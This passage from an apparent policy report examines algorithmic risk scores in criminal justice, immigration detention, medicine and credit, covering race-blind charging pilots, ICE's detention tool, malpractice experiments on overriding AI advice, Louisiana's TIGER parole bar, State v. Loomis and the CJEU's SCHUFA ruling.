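The closest real test of masking in criminal justice involves prosecutors, who decide whether to charge the people police arrest. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues worked with a large American district attorney's office to build software that removed signs of race from police reports. The software searched for explicit mentions of race, hair and eye colour, names, addresses and neighbourhoods. It had to hide "black" in "black male" but keep it in "black jacket". It also hid officers' names, because prosecutors may remember where an officer works. It replaced people's names with numbered labels such as "Victim 1" so that a prosecutor could still follow who did what.

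Prosecutors first read the redacted report and recorded a provisional decision. A day or two later, they saw the full file, including any photographs and video, and made the final decision. If they changed their minds, they had to explain why.

About 57% of the roughly 400 cases with a redacted review ended in charges, compared with 52% of other cases. After adjusting for differences between the cases, the researchers found no significant effect. Prosecutors charged 68% of Hispanic suspects after a redacted review and 51% without one, but this gap was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The researchers had expected little effect, because six years of earlier decisions in the same office had shown no significant racial difference after similar adjustments. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about what masking would do where bias is common.

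The provisional decisions were harsher than the final ones. Prosecutors provisionally favoured charges in 68% of the cases they reviewed this way, and they changed their decision in about a third of cases. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that removing names may have made suspects seem less human. Alternatively, prosecutors may have expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence, or may have chosen "charge" to avoid having to justify switching from dismissal later. The pilot cannot separate these explanations, because the full file restored the names and added new evidence at the same time.

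### How much of the signal remains

A law California passed in 2022 has required all its prosecutors to use race-blind charging since 2025. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers "direct means of identifying the race" of suspects, victims and witnesses. In practice, offices must hide explicit mentions of race, names and descriptions of skin colour, but don't have to hide addresses.

At least half of the state's 58 county prosecutors' offices use bc2, a newer version of the pilot's software that uses a large language model. They used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Walia and colleagues, who developed bc2, tested it on 1,067 police reports from around the country. A stronger language model looked for missed redactions, and the researchers corrected the resulting error rate using a sample checked by people. In 96.7% of reports, bc2 had removed everything the law requires.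 With an earlier version of its instructions, bc2 had missed some abbreviations, such as "B/M" for a Black man.

Even a perfectly redacted report can contain clues to race. The researchers estimated how well a statistical model could tell a non-White arrestee from a White one in the same county.

| Information available to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| The full report | 0.82 |
| What is left after the redactions California requires | 0.70 |
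| What is left after bc2's wider redactions, including locations | 0.63 |
| Little more than the county and the alleged offence | 0.53 |

The required redactions remove about 41% of the difference between the full report and the bare minimum, and bc2's wider redactions remove about 66%. A neighbourhood can reveal race almost as well as a name can, so a law that hides only direct identifiers leaves in much of the information about race. An experienced local prosecutor might guess race better or worse than the model. In the original pilot, a member of the research team guessed from redacted reports whether a suspect was Black, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.70.

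These figures describe what prosecutors could infer and don't measure their decisions. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a larger trial under the title *Blind Justice*, which is also the main title of the pilot study. They planned to randomise 49,000 cases across five sites, and calculated that a trial of this size would probably detect the near-elimination of a racial gap of 2.75 percentage points. The pilot, with about 400 redacted reviews, was too small to do so. Walia and colleagues reported in September 2026 that a randomised trial had recently finished, but gave no results.

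### Bias that is already in the record

Masking can stop a prosecutor or judge from treating identical records differently, but it cannot correct bias in the records themselves. Suppose two men carry drugs equally often, but police search one man's neighbourhood twice as often, so he has two convictions and the other has one. A judge who can see neither race nor address will still see that the first man has the worse record, and a risk score will still reflect his extra conviction.

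Hiding a defendant's race would prevent prosecutors from correcting for unequal policing as well as from acting on prejudice. *Justice without Sight?*, a critique of California's law, cites Hannah Shaffer's study of 336,000 North Carolina cases. Among prosecutors who blamed racial disparities on bias, Black defendants with criminal records were imprisoned at lower rates than white defendants who looked similar on paper. These prosecutors may have been discounting convictions that they thought reflected heavier policing. The effect of masking therefore depends on whether such correction or prejudice is more common in a given office.

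### Misleading symptoms in medicine

In medicine, even a relevant cue can mislead doctors. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, compared emergency doctors' decisions about testing for a heart attack with a model's risk estimates and the patients' later outcomes. Doctors tested many people at predictably low risk, who did not benefit. They also failed to test many at predictably high risk, some of whom later became seriously ill or died. The study offers suggestive evidence that doctors relied on too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to salient symptoms such as chest pain.

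Hiding chest pain from doctors would make no sense, because it is a real sign of a heart attack. Their mistake is giving it too much weight, and a risk score can help by drawing attention to patients who don't have it. Otherwise, an older patient with diabetes, nausea and a 10% risk might wait while a younger one with chest pain and a 1% risk gets the test. Judges may make a similar mistake with the current charge, which a court could hardly hide either. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite the charge as something judges weigh too heavily.

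In experiments on medical images, hiding information had mixed effects. The radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied were less accurate without the patient's clinical history. An earlier opinion is closer to an irrelevant cue than clinical history is, but initially hiding the AI's output did little to improve the accuracy of the veterinary radiologists Fogliato and colleagues studied. Neither experiment tested the effect of hiding a patient's race or appearance. A hospital could test that most easily with doctors who read scans remotely, since a doctor at the bedside will see the patient anyway.

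### An experiment for bail

Researchers could start with judges who already decide without seeing the defendant, as in Utah, and test how well a model based on mugshots predicts their decisions. If it predicted them as well as it predicts decisions made in court, the link between faces and decisions would have to come mainly from something other than the judge's reaction to the face, such as the police report or the defendant's criminal record.

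Researchers could then run a randomised trial in courts where judges normally see defendants by video. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest varying the size, distance or angle of the screen. A stronger version would turn off the picture but keep the sound in a random half of cases. Researchers should also show judges the risk score in a random half of each group, to find out whether judges use it better when they can't see the face. They should record the bail the judge orders as well as who leaves jail, because some defendants may stay in jail only because they can't afford bail.

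If the judge's reaction to appearance explains the mugshot result, the model should predict decisions much less accurately when the judge can't see the mugshot. By a rough calculation, it would take about 4,500 cases to detect a halving of the 20-point gap between the faces most and least likely to be jailed, and about 60,000 to detect a halving of the 5.5-point gap for grooming.

The trial would also have to compare misconduct between the two groups, allowing for any difference in release rates, because a weaker link between faces and decisions would not by itself show that decisions had improved. If misconduct stayed the same at the same release rate, the mugshots had mostly added noise, whereas a rise would mean they had contained useful information. Detecting a change of two percentage points in misconduct would take around 15,000 cases, many more than the Dane County trial enrolled.

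Some defendants will want the judge to see them, and their lawyers may object to a hearing without a picture. A court could instead use the prosecutors' two-step process, in which the judge records a provisional decision with the picture off, then turns it on and explains any change. Defendants could still be seen, but the final decision would be a weaker test of hiding the picture because the judge would have seen it by then.

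## How do blame, liability and workload turn the right to override into a formality?

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to advise its officers on whether to detain people facing deportation. On 5 June 2017 the agency changed the software so that the tool could no longer recommend release for anyone. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases then fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%, although officers were as free as before to override the tool and order release.

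### A tool that stopped recommending release

ICE has used its Risk Classification Assessment nationally since January 2013. The tool combines database records with interview answers to rate each person as a low, medium or high risk of fleeing and of endangering the public. At first it could recommend release, detention with the option of paying a bond, detention without bond, or leaving the decision to a supervisor. Officers must give reasons only when they disagree with the recommendation (Koulish and Evans, 2020, *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*). A supervisor then reviews the case and makes the final decision.

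Hausman compared decisions just before and just after the 2017 change, so a gradual shift in whom ICE arrested could not explain a sudden drop in releases on one date. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. The people officers saw were much the same as the week before, so officers who were judging each person's risk for themselves should have overridden many of these new recommendations. But they overrode advice to detain only slightly more often than before, and when they did order release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

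The drop can't be attributed to the recommendation alone, because ICE also changed the tool's flight-risk scores and made it refer two thirds fewer cases to supervisors, and Hausman could not fully separate the effects. The agency had also decided to detain more people, and officers may have followed the new software as they would have followed a memo telling them to do so.

ICE officers answer to supervisors, whereas judges who set bail are independent. The judges Angelova and colleagues studied overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, and Hausman knows of no setting in which judges almost never override them. The ICE results are therefore good evidence of how weak a right to override can become inside a hierarchy, but poor evidence about courts.

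### Overrides in one direction

Before the change, ICE officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time and recommendations to detain almost never. They had to give reasons for overrides in either direction, so the effort of writing them cannot explain the difference.

Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, found a similar pattern in 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016. They compared how often officers disagreed with the tool's low and high ratings of risk to public safety.

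| Version of the tool | Disagreement, low-risk cases | Disagreement, high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3, in use around the 2012 election | 33% | 18% |
| 6.3, in use before the 2016 election | 20% | 2% |

Officers may have had private information about some of the people rated low-risk, but politics also seems to have influenced the officers' decisions. On 26 September 2016 their union endorsed Donald Trump, who was campaigning for tougher immigration enforcement. Officers disagreed with 26% of low-risk ratings over the surrounding six weeks, but with 43.5% on the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the next day. The tool had not changed, and the people it rated are unlikely to have become so much more dangerous in two days.

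ICE responded to earlier disagreement by changing the tool. In January 2014 its headquarters told field offices that a new version should bring a "decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override" the recommendations. The new version gave more weight to criminal records, so it rated fewer people low-risk. According to Koulish and Evans, ICE judged the tool partly by how often staff overrode it, which gave its designers a reason to make its recommendations match staff decisions. Officers therefore agreed with the later tool partly because it had been adjusted to fit what they already decided.

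In the New York City area, officers overrode the tool in about 15% of cases rated a low risk to the public in February 2017, and in almost 40% in May. The rate fell in June, when the tool stopped recommending release. Koulish and Evans argue that the officers' resistance helped cause this change to the tool. But in February the government had told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, so the overrides and the change to the tool may both have come from the same shift in policy.

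In Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*, an ICE spokesperson said the tool could still make recommendations about bond. But in 2018, ICE's New York office detained 3,288 people whom the law allowed it to release, and made only one of them eligible for bond.

Detainees can ask an immigration judge to review their detention, but this is a weak check on ICE's risk tool. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, report that ICE withholds the tool's output from the judges, the detainees and their lawyers. They also found that the tool wrongly treated some people with charges related to domestic violence or protection orders as subject to mandatory detention. When officers accepted this mistake, ICE's paperwork told the detainees, who had the most reason to challenge it, that they had no right to a judge's review.

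### How jurors see a doctor who rejects AI advice

Doctors seldom need a superior's consent to reject an algorithm's advice, but they may have to defend the decision in court. The blame model assumes that people are blamed more for a mistake if they went against the advice. Experiments with mock jurors test whether jurors treat doctors this way.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 US adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

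*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves, so the researchers recruited German physicians as well as members of the public.

Comparing two doctors who gave the same dose, one on the AI's advice and the other against it, separates the effect of following the advice from the effect of the treatment. The differences below come from the average ratings in the two studies.

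| Who gave the ratings | Benefit of following the AI, standard dose | Benefit of following the AI, nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| US adults, 2023 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| German adults, 2023 | 0.3 | 0.1 (not significant) |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 0.2 (not significant) | 0.8 |

US participants therefore thought less of a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice than of one who gave it with the AI's support. Both studies conclude that a doctor who receives standard advice is safer accepting it. When the advice is nonstandard, accepting and rejecting it are about equally safe, because a doctor who rejects it gains roughly as much from giving standard care as she loses by contradicting the AI.

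The benefit in the United States shrank by about two thirds between the surveys. People may have become less impressed by medical AI, but the researchers also excluded about a third of the participants in 2020 and nearly half in 2023. The effect may be real in both years even if neither figure reliably measures its size.

A missed diagnosis is closer to the usual problem with alerts. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes a 2025 experiment by Baird and colleagues in which 1,334 people read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient or the patient's family against the radiologist.

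| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its findings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist overrode a correct AI finding, juror support for the radiologist was 17 percentage points lower in the first case and 14 points lower in the second than when no AI was used. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the radiologist got no significant protection from blame unless jurors also heard how rarely the AI missed something. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence that AI increases blame for overriding it than that it reduces blame for following it.

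Disclosing the AI's false-alarm rate removed the penalty in the brain-bleed case but made much less difference in the cancer case, so radiologists cannot count on error rates to protect them. Michael Bernstein, another of the researchers, suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people may treat AI as infallible until someone tells them how often it is wrong.

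Jurors also hear only about overrides that went wrong. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, half of them wrongly, and a radiologist rejects 50 flags, 48 false and two correct. Her overrides spare 48 patients unnecessary tests, but if the other two sued, each jury would hear only about the illness she missed. She could avoid both lawsuits by ordering tests for all 100 patients. Baird makes the same point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* and warns that such caution would cause patients anxiety, discomfort and higher costs.

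Fear of a lawsuit can also help patients, for example by making a radiologist slower to dismiss a bleed that an AI has correctly found. It might lead her to look at the scan again, which could improve her judgment, or to order another test instead of using her judgment. Mock-juror experiments cannot show which she would do.

### Reading the scan twice

The same research group then tested whether a different reading routine would protect the radiologist. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's output, 75% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 53% (74 of 140) when she had read it both before and after seeing the output.

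The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the second reading protected her without helping the patient. In practice, reading the scan before seeing the AI's opinion might also prevent some mistakes, as asking for a provisional judgment sometimes does. The experiment can't separate the benefit of reading twice from the benefit of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's.

Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that each practice would have to weigh the extra time a second reading takes against the lower legal risk. A hospital that bought the AI to get through more scans has a reason to choose a single reading, which leaves its radiologists at greater legal risk when they override the AI.

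These experiments suggest that the fear of overriding is reasonable, at least in the United States, but they do not measure how often that fear changes a diagnosis. Participants answered alone after reading a short scenario, while real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate. Most malpractice claims also settle before reaching a jury's decision.

### Opioid scores and the fear of investigation

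A doctor who prescribes opioids can get into trouble even if no patient sues. NarxCare, a system from Bamboo Health, gives US prescribers and pharmacists scores based on state databases of controlled-drug prescriptions. Three scores summarise a patient's use of narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, and a fourth rates the risk of an overdose. Bamboo Health says the overdose score does not predict whether someone will die of an overdose, and that prescribers can use it as a prompt to look more closely at the patient's prescriptions.

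Some patients say a high score ended the discussion. In *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, Elizabeth Amirault, who was in severe pain and about to have a hip replacement, told KFF Health News that a nurse practitioner said to her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." This is one patient's recollection, and the nurse practitioner might have refused anyway after seeing her prescriptions and used the score as an excuse. Even then, the score would have made the refusal harder to challenge, because a patient who can explain why she saw several surgeons still cannot easily dispute the result of a formula.

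Prescribers cannot easily check the formula either. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the overdose score from the company's published description. The company reported a precision of 0.75, meaning three quarters of the people the model flagged had the outcome it was built to detect. The rebuilt models had a precision of between 0.01 and 0.32. They used different data and predicted other outcomes, such as starting treatment for opioid addiction, so the gap does not prove the company's figure wrong. But a doctor deciding whether to override a score has no independent evidence that it is as precise as the company says.

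Authorities can also use prescription records against doctors. Lesly Pompy, a pain specialist in Michigan, told KFF Health News that he believed data systems had contributed to a 2016 raid on his office. He lost his licence and faced criminal charges before a jury acquitted him of all of them. The American Medical Association complained that unreviewed algorithms had led authorities to suspend doctors' prescribing rights without due process. The companies involved say that people make the final decisions, as hospitals and courts say about their own scores.

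*Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated Opioid Risk Assessment* (2026), based on interviews and observation in clinics, found that NarxCare tied doctors' reputations and careers to their patients' risk scores. Some doctors refused to use the scores, while others anticipated them or adapted them to their own practice, but none could escape them completely. The study is good evidence of how doctors experience the system, though it cannot show how many prescriptions they would have written without NarxCare.

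Doctors fear investigation even without risk scores. *Healthcare provider knowledge, beliefs, and attitudes regarding opioids for chronic non-cancer pain*, a review of pre-pandemic interview studies, includes five studies in which 70 clinicians discussed this fear. The fear made them less willing to prescribe opioids, and one described feeling "under the microscope". A visible score may make the fear worse, because an investigator could later ask why the doctor ignored it.

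Regulators want some doctors to prescribe less. KFF Health News reports that monitoring has coincided with a fall in opioid prescriptions, though the evidence is mixed on whether it has curbed the epidemic. *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article, argues that police use of the databases also coerces doctors into reducing doses for patients who need them. Both effects are plausible, because a doctor who fears a licensing board has reason to avoid any prescription that looks bad in a database, even a justified one.

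An overdose can be traced to the doctor who signed the prescription, but a patient who goes home in pain may leave no record, even though sudden changes in dose can bring withdrawal, depression and a higher risk of suicide. A doctor can always depart from a low risk score by refusing to prescribe, but departing from a high one by prescribing may put her career at risk.

### Employees with a target to meet

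An employer can leave the right to override in place but weaken it by setting a target that staff can meet only by following the advice. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth Group acquired with naviHealth in 2020. The tool compares a patient with past patients and forecasts how many days of nursing-home or rehabilitation care the patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private health plans mainly for older Americans, which save money when a patient's care ends sooner.

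In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the health news outlet STAT that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the tool's forecast, and later within 1%. On a 20-day forecast, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to the average across patients, an employee could allow one person an extra week, but only by cutting the same number of days from other patients' stays. Either way, she could not act on information the tool lacked if it showed that most of her patients needed longer than forecast.

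UnitedHealth replied that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage. It said the tool is a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This explains who formally decides, but not whether the employees who prepared those decisions were free to ignore the forecast.

Families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgment, and that patients who appealed against its denials won more than 90% of the time. Very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than most, so that figure, even if accurate, can't be applied to all denials. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good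 faith to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The contract claim relies on plan documents that said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

An insurer can defend a target as a way to make decisions consistent. If one employee approves 30 days of care and another approves 15 for similar patients, at least one of them is probably wrong, and a forecast could bring their decisions closer together. But a limit of 1% treats almost every difference between patients as noise. A range based on the size of the tool's past errors would leave more room for a patient who recovers slowly.

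### Minutes per case

People can also be unable to override a score because they have no time to find a reason to. Bail hearings in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied lasted less than five minutes, and Kentucky's judges made their decisions over the phone about as quickly.

Suppose a judge has 60 cases in a five-hour shift, or five minutes for each. She can follow the recommendation in five minutes, but an override takes her ten because she has to check the record and explain her decision. If she overrides in 12 cases, she finishes an hour late. To finish on time, she would have to cut the other 48 cases to less than four minutes each. She can keep to the schedule only if she usually follows the advice, even though nobody has told her to.

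Insurers' doctors may have much less time than that. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system checked each diagnosis against a list of those the insurer accepted for the procedure; it did not use a risk score. Cigna said that the system sped up payments and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Still, a doctor cannot read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so anything in it that the system had not checked could not have affected the decision.

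There is less evidence on what happens between these extremes. Koulish and Calvo expected busy immigration officers to disagree with the tool less, because reading a file and writing an objection take time. They also thought hurried officers might rely more on gut feeling. Heavier caseloads were associated with less bias towards detention among officers using the earlier version of the tool, and with more among those using the later version.

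A heavy workload may therefore push people further toward the easiest response, which is not always agreement. An officer who distrusts every release recommendation can reject them all as quickly as another officer accepts them, especially if a stock phrase is enough as a reason. Neither officer would be considering the details of each case.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

ICE officers and Kentucky judges must explain why they override a recommendation, but not why they follow one. The prosecutors who tested race-blind charging had to give an explanation only if they changed their minds. A rule like this makes one option more work than the other, even if the required explanation is short.

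There is a good argument for such rules. If most overrides make decisions worse, as in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the system should discourage them. A judge can easily write down that a defendant has threatened a witness, but if she merely dislikes the defendant's manner, she will struggle to find a reason she would want others to read. Requiring written reasons should therefore stop more bad overrides than good ones.

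Police stops offer some support for this argument. Hausman cites a study by Mummolo of a rule that made New York City police officers document their street stops more fully. The officers made fewer stops, and a larger share of their searches found contraband. They seem to have mainly given up the stops with the weakest grounds. However, officers had to do the paperwork for using legal power against someone, not for disagreeing with an algorithm. An officer without a good reason for a stop could also do nothing, whereas a judge has to decide the case.

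Immigration detention shows how the same kind of rule can fail. Officers gave reasons for overriding well over half of the release recommendations, so having to give reasons did little to stop them from detaining people. Evans and Koulish report that supervisors were told in training to override the tool when it conflicted with local detention policy. A reason that matched local policy was therefore likely to be accepted, even if it had little to do with the person's risk. After June 2017, an officer who wanted to release someone had to persuade a supervisor whose agency had just removed release from the tool's list of recommendations.

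The value of written reasons for an override depends on who reads them and what they want. A reader who checks whether the reasons are true and relevant can improve overrides, but one who checks only whether the outcome suits the agency will mainly teach staff which outcome to choose. Some useful private information is also hard to write down. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient looks worse before she can say why, and a form that requires a measurable sign would lead her to wait for one.

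An organisation could remove the imbalance by asking for a short reason whether the person follows the advice or overrides it. Doing this in every case would double the paperwork, and people would soon learn a stock phrase for agreement too. Asking in a random sample of cases would take less work and still make automatic agreement slightly risky.

### Conditions that recur

In most of these cases, as in bail, one kind of mistake is much easier to see than the other. Judges still reject a large share of the advice they get, so this difference alone does not make the right to override a formality.

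The right to override becomes much weaker when someone with power over the decision-maker's job also compares the decisions with the advice. ICE supervisors can reverse an officer's release order, licensing boards can suspend a doctor, and an insurer's managers can set a target for days of care. Judges mostly lack such a superior, though elections can have a similar effect, as with the judges who became more willing to detain just before a vote. This difference could explain why judges override advice to detain so much more often than immigration officers do. Another possible explanation is that people who choose to work in immigration enforcement favour detention more than judges do to begin with.

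Lack of time makes these pressures harder to resist, because a decision-maker who expects to have to defend an override needs longer to prepare it. The pressures are also harder to resist when patients or detainees cannot see or understand the score, because they cannot then point out errors that would give the decision-maker a reason to depart from the advice and some protection for doing so.

The pressure usually works against leniency. Immigration officers were free to detain people the tool would have released, and a doctor can refuse opioids to a patient with a low score, but either may find it nearly impossible to be more lenient than the tool. An organisation can therefore point to thousands of overrides as proof that its staff use their own judgment, even if almost none of them helped the people the tool had wrongly rated as dangerous.

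## When does the law treat the score as the decision?

### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis faced five charges over a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

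Loomis argued on three grounds that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He could not check its accuracy because the company kept its formula secret. The score described a group of similar people, although he had a right to an individual sentence. It also took his sex into account.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously upheld the sentence. The court reasoned that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him. It agreed that a score based on group data would raise a due process problem if it determined the sentence, but allowed judges to weigh the score with other information. The court noted that the state's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such tools in about 10%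 of cases, and it expected judges to use similar discretion.

The court set limits on that use. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must carry five written cautions:

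- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- The company designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

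These limits are hard to reconcile with the uses the court approved. The court said judges may use COMPAS to identify low-risk offenders who are heading for prison and give them an alternative. But a judge who spares one offender because of a low score and imprisons another who lacks one has used the score to decide who goes to prison.

The requirement for independent factors is also easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose two men have committed the same serious crime and have the same long record, and the judge could reasonably give either of them prison or probation. She imprisons only the one with the high score and explains that his crime was serious and his record long. Those reasons support the sentence, but the score made the difference. She meets the requirement if the other factors are enough to justify the sentence, even if she would not have chosen it without the score.

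Loomis's judge said he would have given exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the supreme court accepted this. He may well have been right, since COMPAS also uses the criminal record and would often support the sentence a judge would choose without it. But an appeal court can't confirm this by reading the judge's reasons, because it can't rerun the sentencing without the score.

Two justices wrote separately about this problem. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, and pointed out that the main opinion used the two words interchangeably. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the supreme court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they had turned down its maker's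 offer to file a brief. The written cautions give a trial judge little more information, and similar cautions did not change laypeople's bail decisions in the experiment described earlier.

### Louisiana's bar on parole

Louisiana has gone much further than Wisconsin allowed. Under its earlier law, a low-risk score was one of several conditions that let a prisoner win parole by a majority vote. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) made a low-risk score a condition of any parole under the ordinary procedure and also required a unanimous vote. The Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024) summarises another law from the same session, which ended parole for most offences committed from 1 August 2024. The score therefore mainly affects people imprisoned for earlier crimes.

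The score comes from TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), which the state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed to identify prisoners who needed counselling, classes or job training. ProPublica and Verite News reported in 2025 that most of its factors concern the prisoner's past, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations. The score doesn't take into account anything a prisoner does to reform. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high scores, although not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Seven criminal justice experts told the reporters that no other state uses risk scores to rule out parole automatically.

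Two prisoners with the same rating were treated differently before and after the law changed. In 2021 Alonzo Allen, who was serving 40 years for drug and gun offences, came before the board with a moderate score. The prison warden praised his work on his addictions, a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had a similar record and the same rating. Two months before his hearing in 2024, officials told him that he was no longer eligible. Allen's success does not prove that the board predicted reoffending better than TIGER. But the board could previously have considered Alexander's eyesight, and the law now prevents it from doing so.

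A moderate or high score acts as a binding rule that rules out release. A low score serves only as a prediction and gets the prisoner a hearing, where any board member can still block release.

Parole has since fallen steeply, from 858 releases in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office to 185 in his first two years, according to Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026). Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, which would have reduced releases to about 343 if the parole board had kept approving 48% of cases. The rest of the drop came from a fall in the approval rate to 26%.

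TIGER can explain only part of this. Landry appointed five of the board's seven members, and prisoners now need a clean disciplinary record for three years instead of one. The board's executive director also says that reforms in 2017 had already led to the release of many prisoners with easier cases. The clearest evidence of the score's effect is that the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of it between August and mid-December 2024. That count excludes people who never got a hearing date.

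The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes prisoners whose scores bar them from parole but who will be released anyway, because state law requires it once they have earned enough credit for good behaviour. The score delays their release but does not prevent it. The board has begun reviewing these cases to decide what supervision the prisoners need, but by then it can no longer decide whether to release them.

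The report also gives a five-year return rate of about 23% for people the board paroled, and nearly twice that for everyone released. The gap suggests that the board could identify people who were less likely to return. It is only weak evidence that parole prevents crime, since the board presumably chose safer people to begin with.

Several legal scholars told ProPublica that the law might violate the US Constitution's ban on increasing the punishment for a crime after it was committed. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the Supreme Court asked whether a change in parole rules created a significant risk of longer imprisonment. A prisoner such as Alexander could point to his cancelled hearing and to a score he cannot improve. The state could reply that parole was never guaranteed, and that some board members already refused anyone with a moderate score. No court appears to have ruled on the argument.

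### The SCHUFA judgment

In Louisiana, a statute makes the score decisive. European Union law also covers scores that are decisive only in practice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

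SCHUFA, a German company, scores people's creditworthiness and sells the scores to lenders. A lender denied a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It explained its method only in broad terms, called the factors and weights a trade secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability, and that SCHUFA, the credit agency, made that calculation automatically. It also reasoned that the score significantly affected OQ, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

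It therefore made no difference that a bank employee could in theory have approved the loan. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the law treated only the bank as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know the formula.

The finding about banks concerned low scores. A bank may reject many applicants with good scores, for example because they have lost their jobs, and still refuse nearly everyone with a bad score. By this reasoning, frequent overrides in one direction would not show that people decide independently of the score in the other. US immigration officers often overrode advice to release and almost never overrode advice to detain, so they would be in much the same position as the banks if EU law applied to them.

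Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) welcomes the ruling but points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank follows it automatically and only information when another weighs it against other facts. This creates a practical difficulty because SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions when it collects their data, before it knows how each client will use the score. One solution would be to treat every credit score as a decision, however lenders use it.

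### What the judgment could mean for a hospital

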